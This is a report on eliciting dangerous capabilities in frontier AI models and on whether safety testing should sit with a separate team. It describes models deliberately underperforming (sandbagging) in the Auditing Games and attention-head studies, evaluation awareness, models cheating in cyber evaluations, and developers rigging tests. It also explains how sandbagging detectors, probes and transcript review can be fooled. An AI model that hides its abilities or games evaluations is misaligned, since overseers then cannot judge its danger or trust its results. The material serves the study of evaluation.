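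They first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with harmful requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model's scores on a general science benchmark held up. For biology, they then trained the model to use a web browser and gave it specialist data, including laboratory protocols in which it had to find errors inserted by another model. For cybersecurity, they gave it a command line and hacking tools and trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges.

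Fine-tuning raised the biology scores substantially. On one set of written questions about the stages of making a biological weapon, the public version scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version scored above the expert baseline of about 20%. The fine-tuned version still scored below the expert baseline on debugging laboratory protocols.

In cybersecurity, the same effort achieved little. The score on professional-level challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error, and the model completed none of the simulated network attacks without hints. Wallace and colleagues say the results differed because most of the biology gain came from removing refusals and adding the browser, and neither change helped much with the cyber tasks. The original model never refused these tasks. The fine-tuned model didn't try to browse in 74% of runs, and browsing turned up something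 helpful in only 4%. The researchers also tried training on successful solutions and having the model choose the best of several next steps, but none of the extra methods added more than four points.

The fine-tuned model did no better overall than OpenAI's o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below its High threshold, though it led by a point on one biology test. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and agreed that the model did not reach High. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the fine-tuning used the company's "field-leading training stack". The safety evaluation therefore depended on the skills and software that OpenAI uses to improve its models, and a safety team cut off from the training staff could not have run it in this form.

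Even this was not full elicitation, because the scaffolds were simple and the training data limited, as Wallace and colleagues acknowledge. In many of the cyber failures, the model misunderstood its tools' time limits, wasted time on slow commands or gave up on promising approaches. The researchers attribute these failures to the model's weak general skills as an agent. Some also look like the gross failures that AISI, in its checklist, tells testers to find and fix, and a better scaffold might have prevented them.

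### Evaluators far from the developers

Most published tests of AI models come from academics who have no connection with the companies that build them. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited this literature in *Frontier Lag*. They searched OpenAlex, a database of scholarly work, for papers from January 2022 to April 2026 that mentioned language models or common model names, and found 112,303 records. They then used a language model to screen the titles and abstracts, keeping 18,574 papers that tested a named model on applied work, such as medicine, law, coding or education, and reported a numerical result.

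The auditors compared the strongest model tested in each paper with the strongest one available to the public at the time, using an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks. In 10,341 of the 12,668 papers where they could make this comparison, or 82%, the tested model was behind the frontier. Some of these models were old, and others were cheaper versions of current ones. The median gap was about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and it grew over the years. In 810 of the 8,775 papers from 2025, the strongest model tested was GPT-3.5 or older.

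The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. Most papers didn't report test dates, so Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication. Among the 746 papers with a usable date, the median gap was about a third as large.

The papers reported their test set-ups poorly. The auditors obtained the full text of 4,766 papers, and about 72% described the prompting strategy. Of those that tested a model with an optional reasoning mode, 21.2% stated whether it was on. Only 5.6% of the papers on models that can use tools stated whether the model had access to any. Only 1.18% reported every setting that applied. Readers of the other papers have little basis for estimating how likely the test was to find an ability, which they need to know to interpret a null result.

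Small losses can also compound. Gringras and Salahshoor illustrate this with nine choices about the model and its set-up, each of which preserves 95% of performance. If the effects are independent, the model reaches about 63% of its full performance (0.95^9). At 90% each, it reaches only 39%. These figures illustrate compounding and don't estimate the loss in any actual paper, because real settings interact and a larger budget can partly make up for a weak scaffold.

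Nobody reran the experiments, so the audit doesn't show that better testing would have reversed any paper's conclusion. It also doesn't establish why researchers chose weaker models, though cost, access and slow publication are obvious possible reasons. Few of the papers were safety evaluations. Still, the audit suggests that testing can be weak when evaluators work outside the AI companies with small budgets and no shared reporting standard. AISI and METR are also outside the companies, but they test recent models and publish their token budgets, so working outside the companies doesn't by itself explain weak testing.

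### Why these gaps don't settle the question of teams

All of this evidence shows that effort, skill and access affect the score, but almost none of it isolates the effect of having a separate team. In METR's 2024 study, OpenAI's work added far more than METR's did, but OpenAI was training a raw model and METR was trying to improve a finished one. Epoch AI and OpenAI used different scaffolds for GPT-5.1, and either could have adopted the other's without merging staff.

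A fair experiment would give the people who trained a model and an equally skilled separate team the same checkpoint, tools, computing budget and number of weeks, then compare their scores. A second round could let the separate team consult the trainers. If its scores then rose to match theirs, the original gap would be due to lost knowledge, which a company can fix with better handovers.

Until someone runs such an experiment, the case for shared elicitation is stronger for some causes of under-elicitation than for others. A separate team can raise token caps and allow more attempts on its own. But it needs the developer's cooperation to remove refusals or fine-tune a closed model, and its results will depend on the terms of its access.

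### When strong elicitation overstates the danger

A score from heavy elicitation can also mislead if the people a company worries about could never reproduce it. Testers following AISI's protocol therefore consider each attacker's skill and resources, and McFadyen and colleagues treat scores at very large budgets as evidence mainly of what well-resourced actors could do.

The gpt-oss study shows how wide the difference can be. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional-level hacking tasks at least once. That might be practical for a well-funded group searching open-source code on its own machines, but hundreds of failed attempts against a live system would probably attract attention. Assembling some of the biology training data also took more expertise than a novice is likely to have.

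The test environment can also overstate a model's capability. The US standards agency NIST reports that the model Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, using up to 100 million tokens per attempt. But the simulated network had no active defenders, imposed no penalty for setting off alarms and contained a deliberate route for the attacker. NIST limits its conclusion to small, weakly defended systems that the attacker can already get into. Models may also succeed by cheating. In July 2026, AISI reported finding cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations, so testers need to check how a model succeeded before treating a high score as evidence of skill.

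These objections apply least to the computing budget. In a study of simulated network attacks, AISI found that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59% and required no particular technical skill from the operator. Amateurs can pay for longer runs, and token prices keep falling. Tests meant to represent them should therefore include generous budgets, even if they leave out custom fine-tuning.

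Leaving out fine-tuning is harder to justify for an open-weight model, because once one expert has removed the refusals and shared the result, an amateur only has to download it. People have already published such versions of several open models.

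## Models that underperform on purpose

The remedies for under-elicitation assume that a model does as well as its prompts, tools and budget allow. A sandbagging model underperforms deliberately, so more effort of the same kind may not help. For example, raising the token cap on a hacking test helps a model that was running out of tokens, but a model that is answering as a weaker one would will only produce a longer attempt at the weaker level.

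Software around a model can also lower its score. In June 2026, the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) pointed out that Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 described measures that limited the model's effectiveness on requests to develop frontier language models. According to Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity*, a classifier would detect such work and the model's performance would then silently degrade. Two days after publishing the card, Anthropic revised it and noted that the earlier edition had described the initial version of these safeguards. An outside tester who ran AI research tasks through that version could have recorded a low score because of the safeguards, rather than the model's ability or motives.

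### Why a safety test might lower a score

Dyer, Jarne Ornia and colleagues (2025), in *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem*, work out when underperformance would pay. Their imaginary agent takes a series of tests and earns a reward equal to its danger score on each one. If its running total reaches a threshold, the developer withdraws it and it loses everything it has earned. If it stays below the threshold, it goes on to a period without supervision, worth

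(number of later tasks) × (average reward from its most dangerous action).

In one simulation, an agent faces 50 tests and a threshold of 1,000. The most dangerous action earns 78.4 on average, so an agent that always chose it would cross the threshold after about 13 tests and end with nothing. An agent that stayed below the threshold could expect 7,840 from 100 later tasks. The best strategy is to score highly for the first five to ten tests and then mix in weaker answers. With a stricter threshold of 200, the agent has to hold back sooner.

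Dyer and colleagues also propose a statistical test for this pattern that needs only the sequence of scores, so an evaluator could apply it without access to the model's weights. But their agent knows the threshold and the length of the evaluation, and a real model may know neither. The incentive to underperform depends on what a high score leads to, and this point is more useful for organising tests. A high score on a dangerous-capability evaluation can lead to retraining or a delayed release, unlike one on a programming benchmark.

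A model has to notice that difference to respond to it. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's ability to recognise a test. A model that recognises a test might sandbag, but it might equally try harder or behave better. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that cues about an evaluation's consequences can be enough to make a model underperform, even if nobody has trained it to deceive.

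Models can underperform when told to. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) summarises an experiment in which researchers measured models on MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark, and then instructed them to hit particular scores. Models that were better at reasoning and following instructions were more susceptible to these instructions. As models become more useful, they therefore also seem to become more able to sandbag. The experiment provides little evidence about whether a model would do so unasked.

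### What developers report about current models

The Mythos 5.1 system card reports that Anthropic's monitoring found no instances of sandbagging, though the monitoring could have missed some. The card also ranks the model among the most capable Anthropic has tested at controlling what appears in its written reasoning and at completing covert side tasks without detection. Anthropic takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

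Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It lists as limitations that these capabilities may be stronger than Anthropic believes and that evaluation awareness may be more common.

Evaluation awareness seems to be rising. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5 in June 2026, it reported that the model stated that it suspected it was being tested significantly more often than earlier models had. For Mythos 5.2, released in November, the company also looked for awareness that the model did not put into words. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed transcripts of behavioural audits, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant the awareness was connected to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared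 with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

These figures come from *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a forum post objecting that the system card gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, the awareness changed the model's behaviour. The objection seems fair. The audits also test what the model tends to do, so the 43% can't be read as a rate of sandbagging on dangerous-capability evaluations.

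### A blind test of the detectives

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports the most thorough test of whether evaluators could catch a sandbagging model. Researchers from the AI Security Institute, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic split into two teams. A red team of three or four people prepared five models, two of which hid abilities. Without knowing how the red team had trained the models, a blue team of similar size had to find out which ones were sandbagging and on which tasks.

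The red team used password-locking, which means training a model to do badly unless its input contains a certain string or format. A higher score with the password shows that the model still has the ability. A model counted as a sandbagger only if the password raised its score by at least ten points on at least one task. The tasks were general reasoning, programming, graduate-level science questions, hacking challenges and tic-tac-toe.

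Cedar, one of the two sandbaggers, was built on a Llama model with 70 billion parameters and imitated one with 8 billion. One reasoning question requires counting the musical instruments in a list that includes five trombones. Cedar correctly answered 11 with the password but answered 8 without it, through the same kind of muddled counting that led the small model to answer 6. Oak, the other sandbagger, underperformed only on hacking challenges, and only when the list of available tools had its usual indentation.

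The three honest models were included to cause false alarms, and two were designed to behave oddly for that reason. In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. In the second, it had another 80 hours and could train the models. The table gives the team's final estimate of the probability that each model was sandbagging. A verdict counted as correct if that estimate was at least 90% for a sandbagger or at most 50% for an honest model.

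| Model | What the red team made | Estimate without training | Estimate with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Underperforms on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Underperforms on hacking challenges | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest, overuses double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest, sometimes switches language | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest, a small model padded to look large | 95% | 95% |

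In the first phase the blue team got only Oak right, and concluded that only Cedar was fit to release. In the second phase it got Cedar and Maple right but changed its mind about Oak, so it finished with two out of five. Taylor and colleagues suspect that the team exaggerated its estimates to meet the winning conditions. Even so, in the first phase it flagged all three honest models and only one of the two sandbaggers, so its flags were not useful evidence of sandbagging. Five models and one blue team are too few to estimate error rates.

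Reading transcripts failed because Cedar's mistakes were those of a real, weaker model. An automated reviewer found "strong evidence" of sandbagging in Baobab. In an earlier trial game with simpler models, the blue team had caught one of two sandbaggers by reading transcripts and raised no false alarms. One of those sandbaggers had learned from examples of a model following instructions to do badly, and it sometimes made obviously deliberate errors.

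Prompting also misled the team. The team tried worked examples and sixteen other prompts, including Bible verses, expecting a sandbagger to show unusually large gains. Cedar gained less than Yew did. Since each honest model responded to different prompts, the team had no sound way to decide how large a gain was suspicious.

The blue team had more success with probes, simple classifiers it trained to judge from a model's internal activity whether the model was being honest. Cedar's probe scores were clearly raised across many tasks. But double negatives also triggered the probes, and the team didn't trust them enough to act on their results.

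### Recovering the ability without finding the cause

Training worked much better. The blue team trained each model repeatedly on a single transcript of a stronger model solving a test question, which brought Cedar above the level it reached with its password. After the game, the researchers found that one hacking demonstration would have raised Oak's score by about 35 points. The password raised it by only 13, so the demonstration would have exaggerated how much Oak was underperforming on purpose.

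Such gains are an unreliable sign of sandbagging because honest models improve too. Baobab scored ten points higher on the science questions after one demonstration, and the blue team continued to suspect it. The small Llama model that the team used as a trusted reference gained ten points on some of the reasoning tasks. Both models had been performing below their ability, but not on purpose.

A company comparing a score with a capability threshold may not need to know whether a low score came from sandbagging or ordinary under-elicitation. It needs to know how capable the model is, and training closes the gap between score and ability in either case. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers explore training on the evaluation task itself rather than wait for a reliable sandbagging detector. The cause still matters beyond the threshold comparison, because a model that hides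 abilities from its developers is a problem in itself, and retraining it on one test doesn't reveal what else it might be doing.

The demonstration also has to come from the right task. Training Cedar on a science question raised its hacking score by 17 points because Cedar underperformed broadly. Training Oak on reasoning or programming did not raise its hacking score. Training both models not to refuse requests didn't help.

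Earlier studies had mostly found much the same. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) found that a few good demonstrations were often enough to recover a locked ability, while reinforcement learning was somewhat less reliable. In the "Elicitation Game" study, Hofstätter and colleagues compared prompting, fine-tuning and steering (altering a model's internal activity as it runs). They also built models with a lock that was harder to break. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the ability even from these models, but steering failed. On programming tasks, only methods that trained the model worked. These included training against refusals, which had not worked in the auditing game. Taylor and colleagues suggest that earlier researchers used training examples much closer to the test.

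In *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks* (November 2026), Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues studied attention heads, which carry information between different parts of a text. They recorded the heads' activity on 400 questions, once when the model was instructed to answer correctly and once when it had an incentive to answer wrongly. Heads whose activity rose and fell together formed groups. In all four models they tested, the links within these groups weakened when the model sandbagged.

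They then switched off the heads that had lost the most links. This recovered more of the hidden performance than switching off random heads, and it lowered the score by at most 1.25 points when the model answered honestly. In a stronger version, they kept the rest of the model fixed and trained small adjustments to those heads on correct demonstrations. The table gives percentage accuracy on MMLU for models told to underperform.

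| Model | No elicitation | Five examples in the prompt | Random noise in the weights | Light fine-tuning | Trained adjustments to heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-24B | 24.3 | 15.6 | 33.0 | 64.9 | 71.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.3 | 73.0 | 56.5 | 57.1 | 70.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47.3 | 51.3 | 45.9 | 60.1 | 63.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 16.5 | 20.0 | 40.7 | 74.5 | 76.8 |

Adjusting the heads gave better and steadier results than fine-tuning, but no method was best everywhere. Five examples in the prompt beat everything else on Qwen but made Mistral worse. On one password-locked version of Mistral, fine-tuning recovered only about 20% accuracy, while five examples in the prompt and the adjusted heads each reached about 51%. The low fine-tuning score contrasts with the auditing game, where one demonstration was enough. The choice of demonstrations may explain part of the difference. Niyigaba and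 colleagues describe drawing theirs from MMLU questions, while Taylor and colleagues used the task on which the model underperformed. A tester who doesn't know how a model is sandbagging would benefit from trying several methods.

### Trained sandbaggers and real ones

In all these experiments, researchers instructed or trained the models to fail. These models can serve as positive controls, but one that underperformed on purpose without such instruction or training might differ from them in important ways.

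Taylor and colleagues think a model that chose to underperform could be either easier or harder to test than one trained to do so. It might work out when and how to underperform in its written reasoning, where a monitor could catch it. Cedar and Oak didn't need to reason about it because the red team had trained them to underperform. On the other hand, password-locked models may be unusually easy to unlock, while a model with a goal of its own might adapt to the testers' efforts. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to think that models might also resist training-based elicitation.

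Instructed sandbagging can be crude enough to detect from the score alone. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) borrows a check that psychologists use on patients who may be faking memory loss. Someone who guesses on 100 four-option questions will get about 25 right, and will get ten or fewer less than once in a thousand attempts. A score far below chance suggests that the person knows the answers and is avoiding them. In the attention-head study, Llama-3.3-70B scored 6.5% on a multiple-choice science test when told to underperform. But the small models in *Below-Chance Blindness* shifted towards particular answer positions, which tends to leave a score near chance. The check would also miss Cedar, because it imitates a weaker model and so gets a similar score to that model.

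Another gap is that the auditing game included no open-ended tasks, such as planning a research programme. Training on a demonstration requires a correct answer, and for tasks like these there may be nobody who can write one.

### What a separate team would have to borrow

The methods that did best need the model's weights, correct solutions to the test and, in most cases, software to train the model. Capability staff usually have all of this. The blue team's failure on Oak shows how much practical setup matters. The team had permission to train on the hacking challenges, and the method would have worked, but they ran out of time before they could set up training on tasks that involve tools.

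The rules of the game also barred the blue team from trying to work out which original model each of the five came from, because comparing a model with its original would have been too informative. A developer's own staff know which checkpoint a model came from and how that checkpoint scored. With that knowledge, the blue team could have seen that Yew's performance reflected its small size. Some of the blue team's errors therefore came from simulating an outside evaluator, and an internal safety team could make the same errors if the company cut it off from the people who trained the model.

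None of this requires the same people to do both jobs. A safety team could borrow the weights, the training software and an engineer who knows how to use them. The team would need them early enough to prepare demonstrations before the evaluation period starts.

### Comparing scores across teams

A model that underperforms only when a high score would count against it will probably score lower on safety tests than its results on ordinary research benchmarks would suggest. If a model matches the best models on long programming tasks but fails hacking challenges that require much the same skills, someone should investigate why. Neither team would notice the mismatch alone, because each would see only its own results.

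This comparison has a fair chance of exposing a model like Oak, which underperformed on a single type of task. It would be less likely to expose Cedar, which the red team made underperform broadly, partly because it expected a uniformly weak profile to look less suspicious. To catch a model like Cedar, the company would need to compare its test results with those of earlier checkpoints, or with its performance on customers' work.

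Scores on different tests also differ for innocent reasons, such as refusals, memorised answers or training data filtered to remove dangerous biology. A mismatch is worth investigating, but on its own it is weak evidence of sandbagging.

A more controlled comparison keeps the questions the same and changes only what the model is told about them. Sandbagging is measured relative to a model's true ability, which may be unknown. *Propensities Please* (2026) addresses this problem by asking harmless questions plainly, keeping the ones the model answers correctly, and asking those again under a heading that presents them as part of a dangerous-capability evaluation. Differences in subject matter then can't explain a drop in the score, but chance still can. A model that answers each question correctly 80% of the time will get only about 80% right on a second try at the questions it passed, even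 if the heading has no effect. A tester should therefore also repeat the questions without the heading and compare the two repeat scores.

Outside evaluators already combine their own results with a developer's, though to judge ability and not specifically to look for sandbagging. In its June 2026 evaluation of Mythos 5, METR ran 38 of its hardest software tasks. These were too easy to set an upper limit on the model's ability, but the results were consistent with a roughly on-trend advance, as was a small amount of additional evidence from Anthropic. For its September 2026 evaluation of Mythos 5.1, METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview, and added a few tests of its own over ten working days. In its November 2026 evaluation of Mythos 5.2, METR referred readers to a separate assessment based on much more internal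 information.

An evaluator with 212 scores can check whether one result is out of line with the rest, but not whether the developer elicited all 212 well. A developer inclined to sandbag would be supplying both the model and the scores used for comparison.

The two teams should be slower to share the safety team's detectors and test questions. The auditing game's rules barred the red team from training its models to defeat detectors that read internal activity, because earlier research had shown that such training can work. A company could accidentally train a model to defeat the safety team's detectors if its training staff used them as a target for improvement. Test questions can also leak into training data. A company can pool its scores, training software and records of past checkpoints while the safety team keeps some of its detectors and questions out of the training process.

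## What independent testers gain and lose

The case for separate teams starts from a difference in incentives. When a new model does badly on a programming benchmark, the researchers who trained it usually suspect a mistake, so they read the transcripts, fix the scaffold, raise the token cap and run the test again. They have little reason to spend another week trying to raise a low score on a test of bioweapons knowledge, because that score helps them release the model.

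Stopping tests early can make a large difference even if everyone is honest. Suppose testers know five ways to elicit an ability, and each has an independent 30% chance of working if the model has it. A team that tries all five will find the ability 83% of the time (1 − 0.7^5), while a team that stops at the first reassuring score will find it 30% of the time. If there was a 50% chance before testing that the model had the ability, and false alarms never happen, a null result lowers that chance to 14% for the team that tried all five and to 41% for the team that stopped early.

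### Who wants which score

Incentives differ by test. For each one, the table gives the result that would suit a team eager to release a model and a shortcut that would help produce it. The entries follow from these incentives and don't describe any particular company.

| Test | Result that suits the team | Shortcut that would help produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Product benchmark | High score | Choosing the most flattering set-up, or training on similar questions |
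| Hacking challenges | High for selling security services, low for avoiding stricter safeguards | A strong scaffold for the sales figures and a basic one for the safety figures |
| Bioweapons knowledge | Low score | Stopping once the score is below the threshold |
| Propensity evaluation | Few violations | Scenarios that the model easily recognises as tests |
| Safeguard test | Few successful attacks | Hurried or inexperienced attackers |

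An independent tester needs different strengths for different kinds of error. Scepticism helps a lot in catching an inflated benchmark score. Correcting a bioweapons score that is too low requires the skill and access to get a better performance out of the model.

Scores from 2025 show how much a model's score can depend on who tests it. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, compared results on part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. Anthropic's testers got 0.21 from Claude Sonnet 3.6, while METR had earlier got 0.51. Anthropic's next model, Sonnet 3.7, scored 0.24 in the company's tests, so the gap between the two teams was ten times the gap between the two models. Anthropic cautioned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's. Google DeepMind first reported about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then recalculated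 the score to allow several attempts and got about 0.72.

These cases fit the idea that developers stop eliciting too early, though not obviously because they want low scores. AI companies want their models to be good at AI research, and DeepMind corrected its own figure. The METR result better supports a different point, that an outside team can sometimes elicit more than the developer did.

Developers also report results that cost them money. OpenAI's own testing led it to treat Astra as possibly Critical in cybersecurity and to pause work on it. But customers pay for hacking skill, so OpenAI's staff had a commercial reason to elicit it well. That incentive is weaker for abilities that no legitimate customer wants, such as planning the release of a pathogen.

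### Developer sandbagging

A company might also run weak tests on purpose. A forum post, *An Introduction to AI Sandbagging*, compares this practice, developer sandbagging, with the emissions scandal in which Volkswagen fitted millions of diesel cars with devices that cut emissions only during tests. In normal driving, the cars could emit up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides.

In the post's main AI example, an imaginary company finds in private tests that its model is much better than people at changing political opinions. The company knows which persuasion benchmark the European regulator uses, so it fine-tunes the model to do badly on it. The model passes, and within weeks political parties are using it to persuade voters on a large scale.

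That company elicited the ability well and then rigged somebody else's test. A company could also rig its own tests by allowing one attempt per task, leaving out a tool or testing a version that refuses. It would find this harder if people with no stake in the release ran the tests. But a developer could still fool an independent examiner by training the model to fail, especially if the developer knows the questions. The examiner would need unpublished questions, and preferably permission to fine-tune the model.

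Intent is also hard to prove, a point conceded in a note to the post. An outsider can't tell whether testers made only one attempt per task because they lacked money, lacked ideas or wanted a low score. A regulator could therefore enforce a standard for elicitation, such as a required success rate on a positive control, more easily than a ban on bad motives.

### Shared assumptions and reporting lines

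Some critics think internal testing fails even when companies act in good faith. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026), a position paper, argues that companies design evaluations to confirm that a product is ready to launch, and that competition cuts the time for adversarial testing. It also criticizes internal red teams for consisting mostly of adult technical professionals, who look for failures they can imagine from their own stage of life and may miss ones that affect children or old people.

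A separate group of software engineers would probably share many of the same assumptions, while a company could add a paediatrician or a virologist to its existing team. The paper's stronger conclusion, that self-evaluation is structurally incapable of ensuring safety, would need evidence that companies can't add such experts.

If a tester's manager is responsible for the release, that manager can set aside an alarming result. A tester in another department reports to someone else, but both departments answer to the same executives, and their staff may own shares in the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that many experts in the field hold equity in AI companies. It recommends independent outside auditors, public registers of conflicts of interest, and cooling-off periods for people who move between an auditor and a company it audits.

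Moving testing outside the company doesn't remove the problem either. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, observe that AI companies largely control what evaluators assess, who does the testing, who pays and what the public learns. An evaluator who hopes for another contract has a reason to be lenient. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes giving evaluators full editorial control and banning payments that depend on the result.

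### The costs of starting from outside

Testers who didn't build a system have to learn how it works. Jerry Page explained in *Methodology Evaluation* (1981), a talk about satellite software at NASA, that work costs more whenever a new group takes it over, because documentation is never complete or perfectly accurate and few people can absorb it all at once.

Independent testers may not know which prompt format works best with a model, or what usually goes wrong when one of its tools times out. They may also lack practical resources, like the training set-up that the blue team in the auditing game had no time to build for Oak. Measures that protect independence can add to these disadvantages. Rotating evaluators makes them less likely to grow close to a developer, but as *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* acknowledges, the new ones have to become familiar with that developer's systems.

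Handoffs also use up testing time. If a team has ten working days and spends three getting the model to run properly with its tools, it loses 30% of the time it had for elicitation. Weaker access is easier to fix, at least inside a company, where a safety team can borrow what it needs from the researchers.

A separate team may also make other staff less likely to report warning signs. A researcher who notices that a new training method has made a model better at hacking might assume that the safety department will find out. The person with the earliest evidence would then have no clear duty to act on it. This is a plausible guess about how staff behave. A company could reduce the risk by making researchers responsible for reporting such signs, whoever runs the formal tests.

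Defence, banking and software engineering have dealt with similar trade-offs for decades. Their records are useful, although few include a direct comparison between separate and shared teams.

### Weapons testing in the United States

The office that develops an American weapon runs developmental testing with its contractors, mainly to find out whether the design meets its specifications. In operational testing, which comes later, ordinary troops use the weapon under realistic conditions. The Project On Government Oversight's *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk* explains that operational testing is designed to show whether a weapon will be useful in combat as well as whether it meets its specifications.

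Congress created an independent office to oversee operational testing in 1983, according to MeriTalk's *DoD Downsizing Operational Test and Evaluation Office*. Critics feared that the armed services were testing weapons inadequately and that Congress was not getting the information it needed, according to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025). The new office had its own staff and reported outside the services. Operational testing also has its own place in the timetable.

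Separate teams may run similar trials, and the later team may find a flaw when it is expensive to fix. The Pentagon has since encouraged integrated testing, in which developmental and operational testers plan trials together and share the data but analyse it independently, so that the developer does not control the verdict.

In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the oversight office. He said it had redundant functions that slowed weapons delivery, and that the cuts would save more than $300 million a year. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) reports that the order limited the office, which had 94 staff, to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. The order also ended the office's authority to hire contractors, who had filled gaps in its staff's expertise. Hegseth put the Navy's deputy for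 test and evaluation in charge of the reorganisation, which gave control of the office to an official from one of the services it checks.

*Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report from Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, examined the effects of the staff cuts. The testing office's authorised civilian posts fell from 89 in May 2025 to 30 in June, then recovered to 45 by January 2026. Its oversight list shrank from 265 programmes in the 2024 fiscal year to 173 in 2025, a drop of about 35%. Several factors contributed to that drop, so the staff cuts may not explain all of it.

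These figures measure how much oversight the office could provide, not how many faulty weapons it caught before the cuts or missed afterwards, so they can't settle whether independent testing is worthwhile. But they show that independence can shrink quickly when the head of the organisation under review controls the staffing. Hegseth's order targeted functions that the law did not require, and GAO asked whether Congress needs explicit rules for overseeing classified programmes and others outside the main category. An AI company's leaders can cut a safety team in the same way, and usually no law prevents them.

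The comparison with weapons testing is weaker for elicitation. A poorly trained crew makes a missile look worse than it is, so the developer has good reason to complain and to help the crew improve, but an AI developer may be happy with a poorly trained tester who makes its model look less dangerous than it is. Weapons testers also start from a description of what the weapon should do, while AI testers have to discover abilities that nobody specified. An independent AI team therefore needs more help from the developer and has less reason to expect it.

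### Model validation in banks

Banks use statistical models to decide who gets a loan and to estimate how much they could lose. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) to set out how banks should check these models. Its central idea was "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can get a model changed.

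For the supervisors, effective challenge of a bank's model depended on incentives, competence and influence. They thought people further from a model's development had a stronger incentive to challenge it, but they also wanted challengers with enough technical knowledge to criticise the model and enough authority to make the bank respond. By these criteria, an independent team testing an AI model also needs the skill to elicit the model's abilities and enough influence that management can't ignore it.

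The supervisors also warned that staff who use a model are less likely to challenge a result that gives them an advantage, and may wrongly believe that a model is sound because its results look good for the bank. A low dangerous-capability score is a similar advantage for a company that wants to release an AI model.

Under the 2011 guidance, validators generally had no responsibility for developing or using the model and no stake in the result. Separate reporting lines could help, but the supervisors wrote that independence was "not an end in itself" and should be judged by actions and outcomes. They accepted that developers and users might do some validation work best, as long as an independent party reviewed it critically and did further checks.

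Supervisors withdrew this guidance on April 17, 2026 (OCC, *Model Risk Management*, 2026). Its replacement, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, still calls for effective challenge, with expertise, sufficient independence and influence. But it says the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review "rather than on organizational structure". According to ProSight's industry guide, *How SR 26-2 Changes the Model Risk Playbook*, banks can justify using outside or shared validators if those people have the expertise and authority to challenge the developers.

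The new guidance is also less demanding in general. Supervisors won't criticise a bank for not following it, and they expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI as too new and fast-changing. The OCC says supervisors plan to request information about banks' use of AI, so they have not yet decided how far these principles should apply to AI.

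The supervisors based both versions on their own experience and the industry's. The 2026 text contains no figures on losses or errors at banks with separate and shared validation teams, so its change of emphasis isn't evidence that separate teams had failed. The banking guidance reflects the supervisors' considered judgement about what a good check requires, and they held to most of it for 15 years.

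Bank validators, unlike AI testers, can compare a model's forecasts with what happened, for example by counting how often a trading desk's losses exceeded the predicted limit. Over time, these comparisons expose weak validators as well as weak models. AI companies can't wait for a real biological attack to show that a dangerous-capability evaluation missed something, so they have to check their testers in advance with positive controls.

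### Windows Vista and the cost of scattered work

Some of the best-known data on organisation and software quality come from Microsoft's Windows Vista. In *The Influence of Organizational Structure on Software Quality*, Nagappan, Murphy and Basili (2008) tried to predict which of Vista's binaries, the compiled files that make up the system, would be prone to failure in the first six months after release. They studied 3,404 binaries containing more than 50 million lines of code.

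The researchers used eight organisational measures, including how many engineers had edited a binary, how many of them had since left the company, how many edits were made, and how widely the edits were spread across Microsoft's departments. They fitted a statistical model to two thirds of the binaries and tested it on the rest, repeating this with 50 random splits. On average, 87% of the binaries the model flagged were failure-prone (its precision), and it flagged 84% of all failure-prone binaries (its recall).

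They then compared the organisational model with five models that used more traditional measures.

| Basis of the prediction | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Organisational structure | 86.2% | 84.0% |
| Amount and frequency of code changes | 78.6% | 79.9% |
| Complexity of the code | 79.3% | 66.0% |
| Dependencies between binaries | 74.4% | 69.9% |
| Share of the code covered by tests | 83.8% | 54.4% |
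| Bugs found before release | 73.8% | 62.9% |

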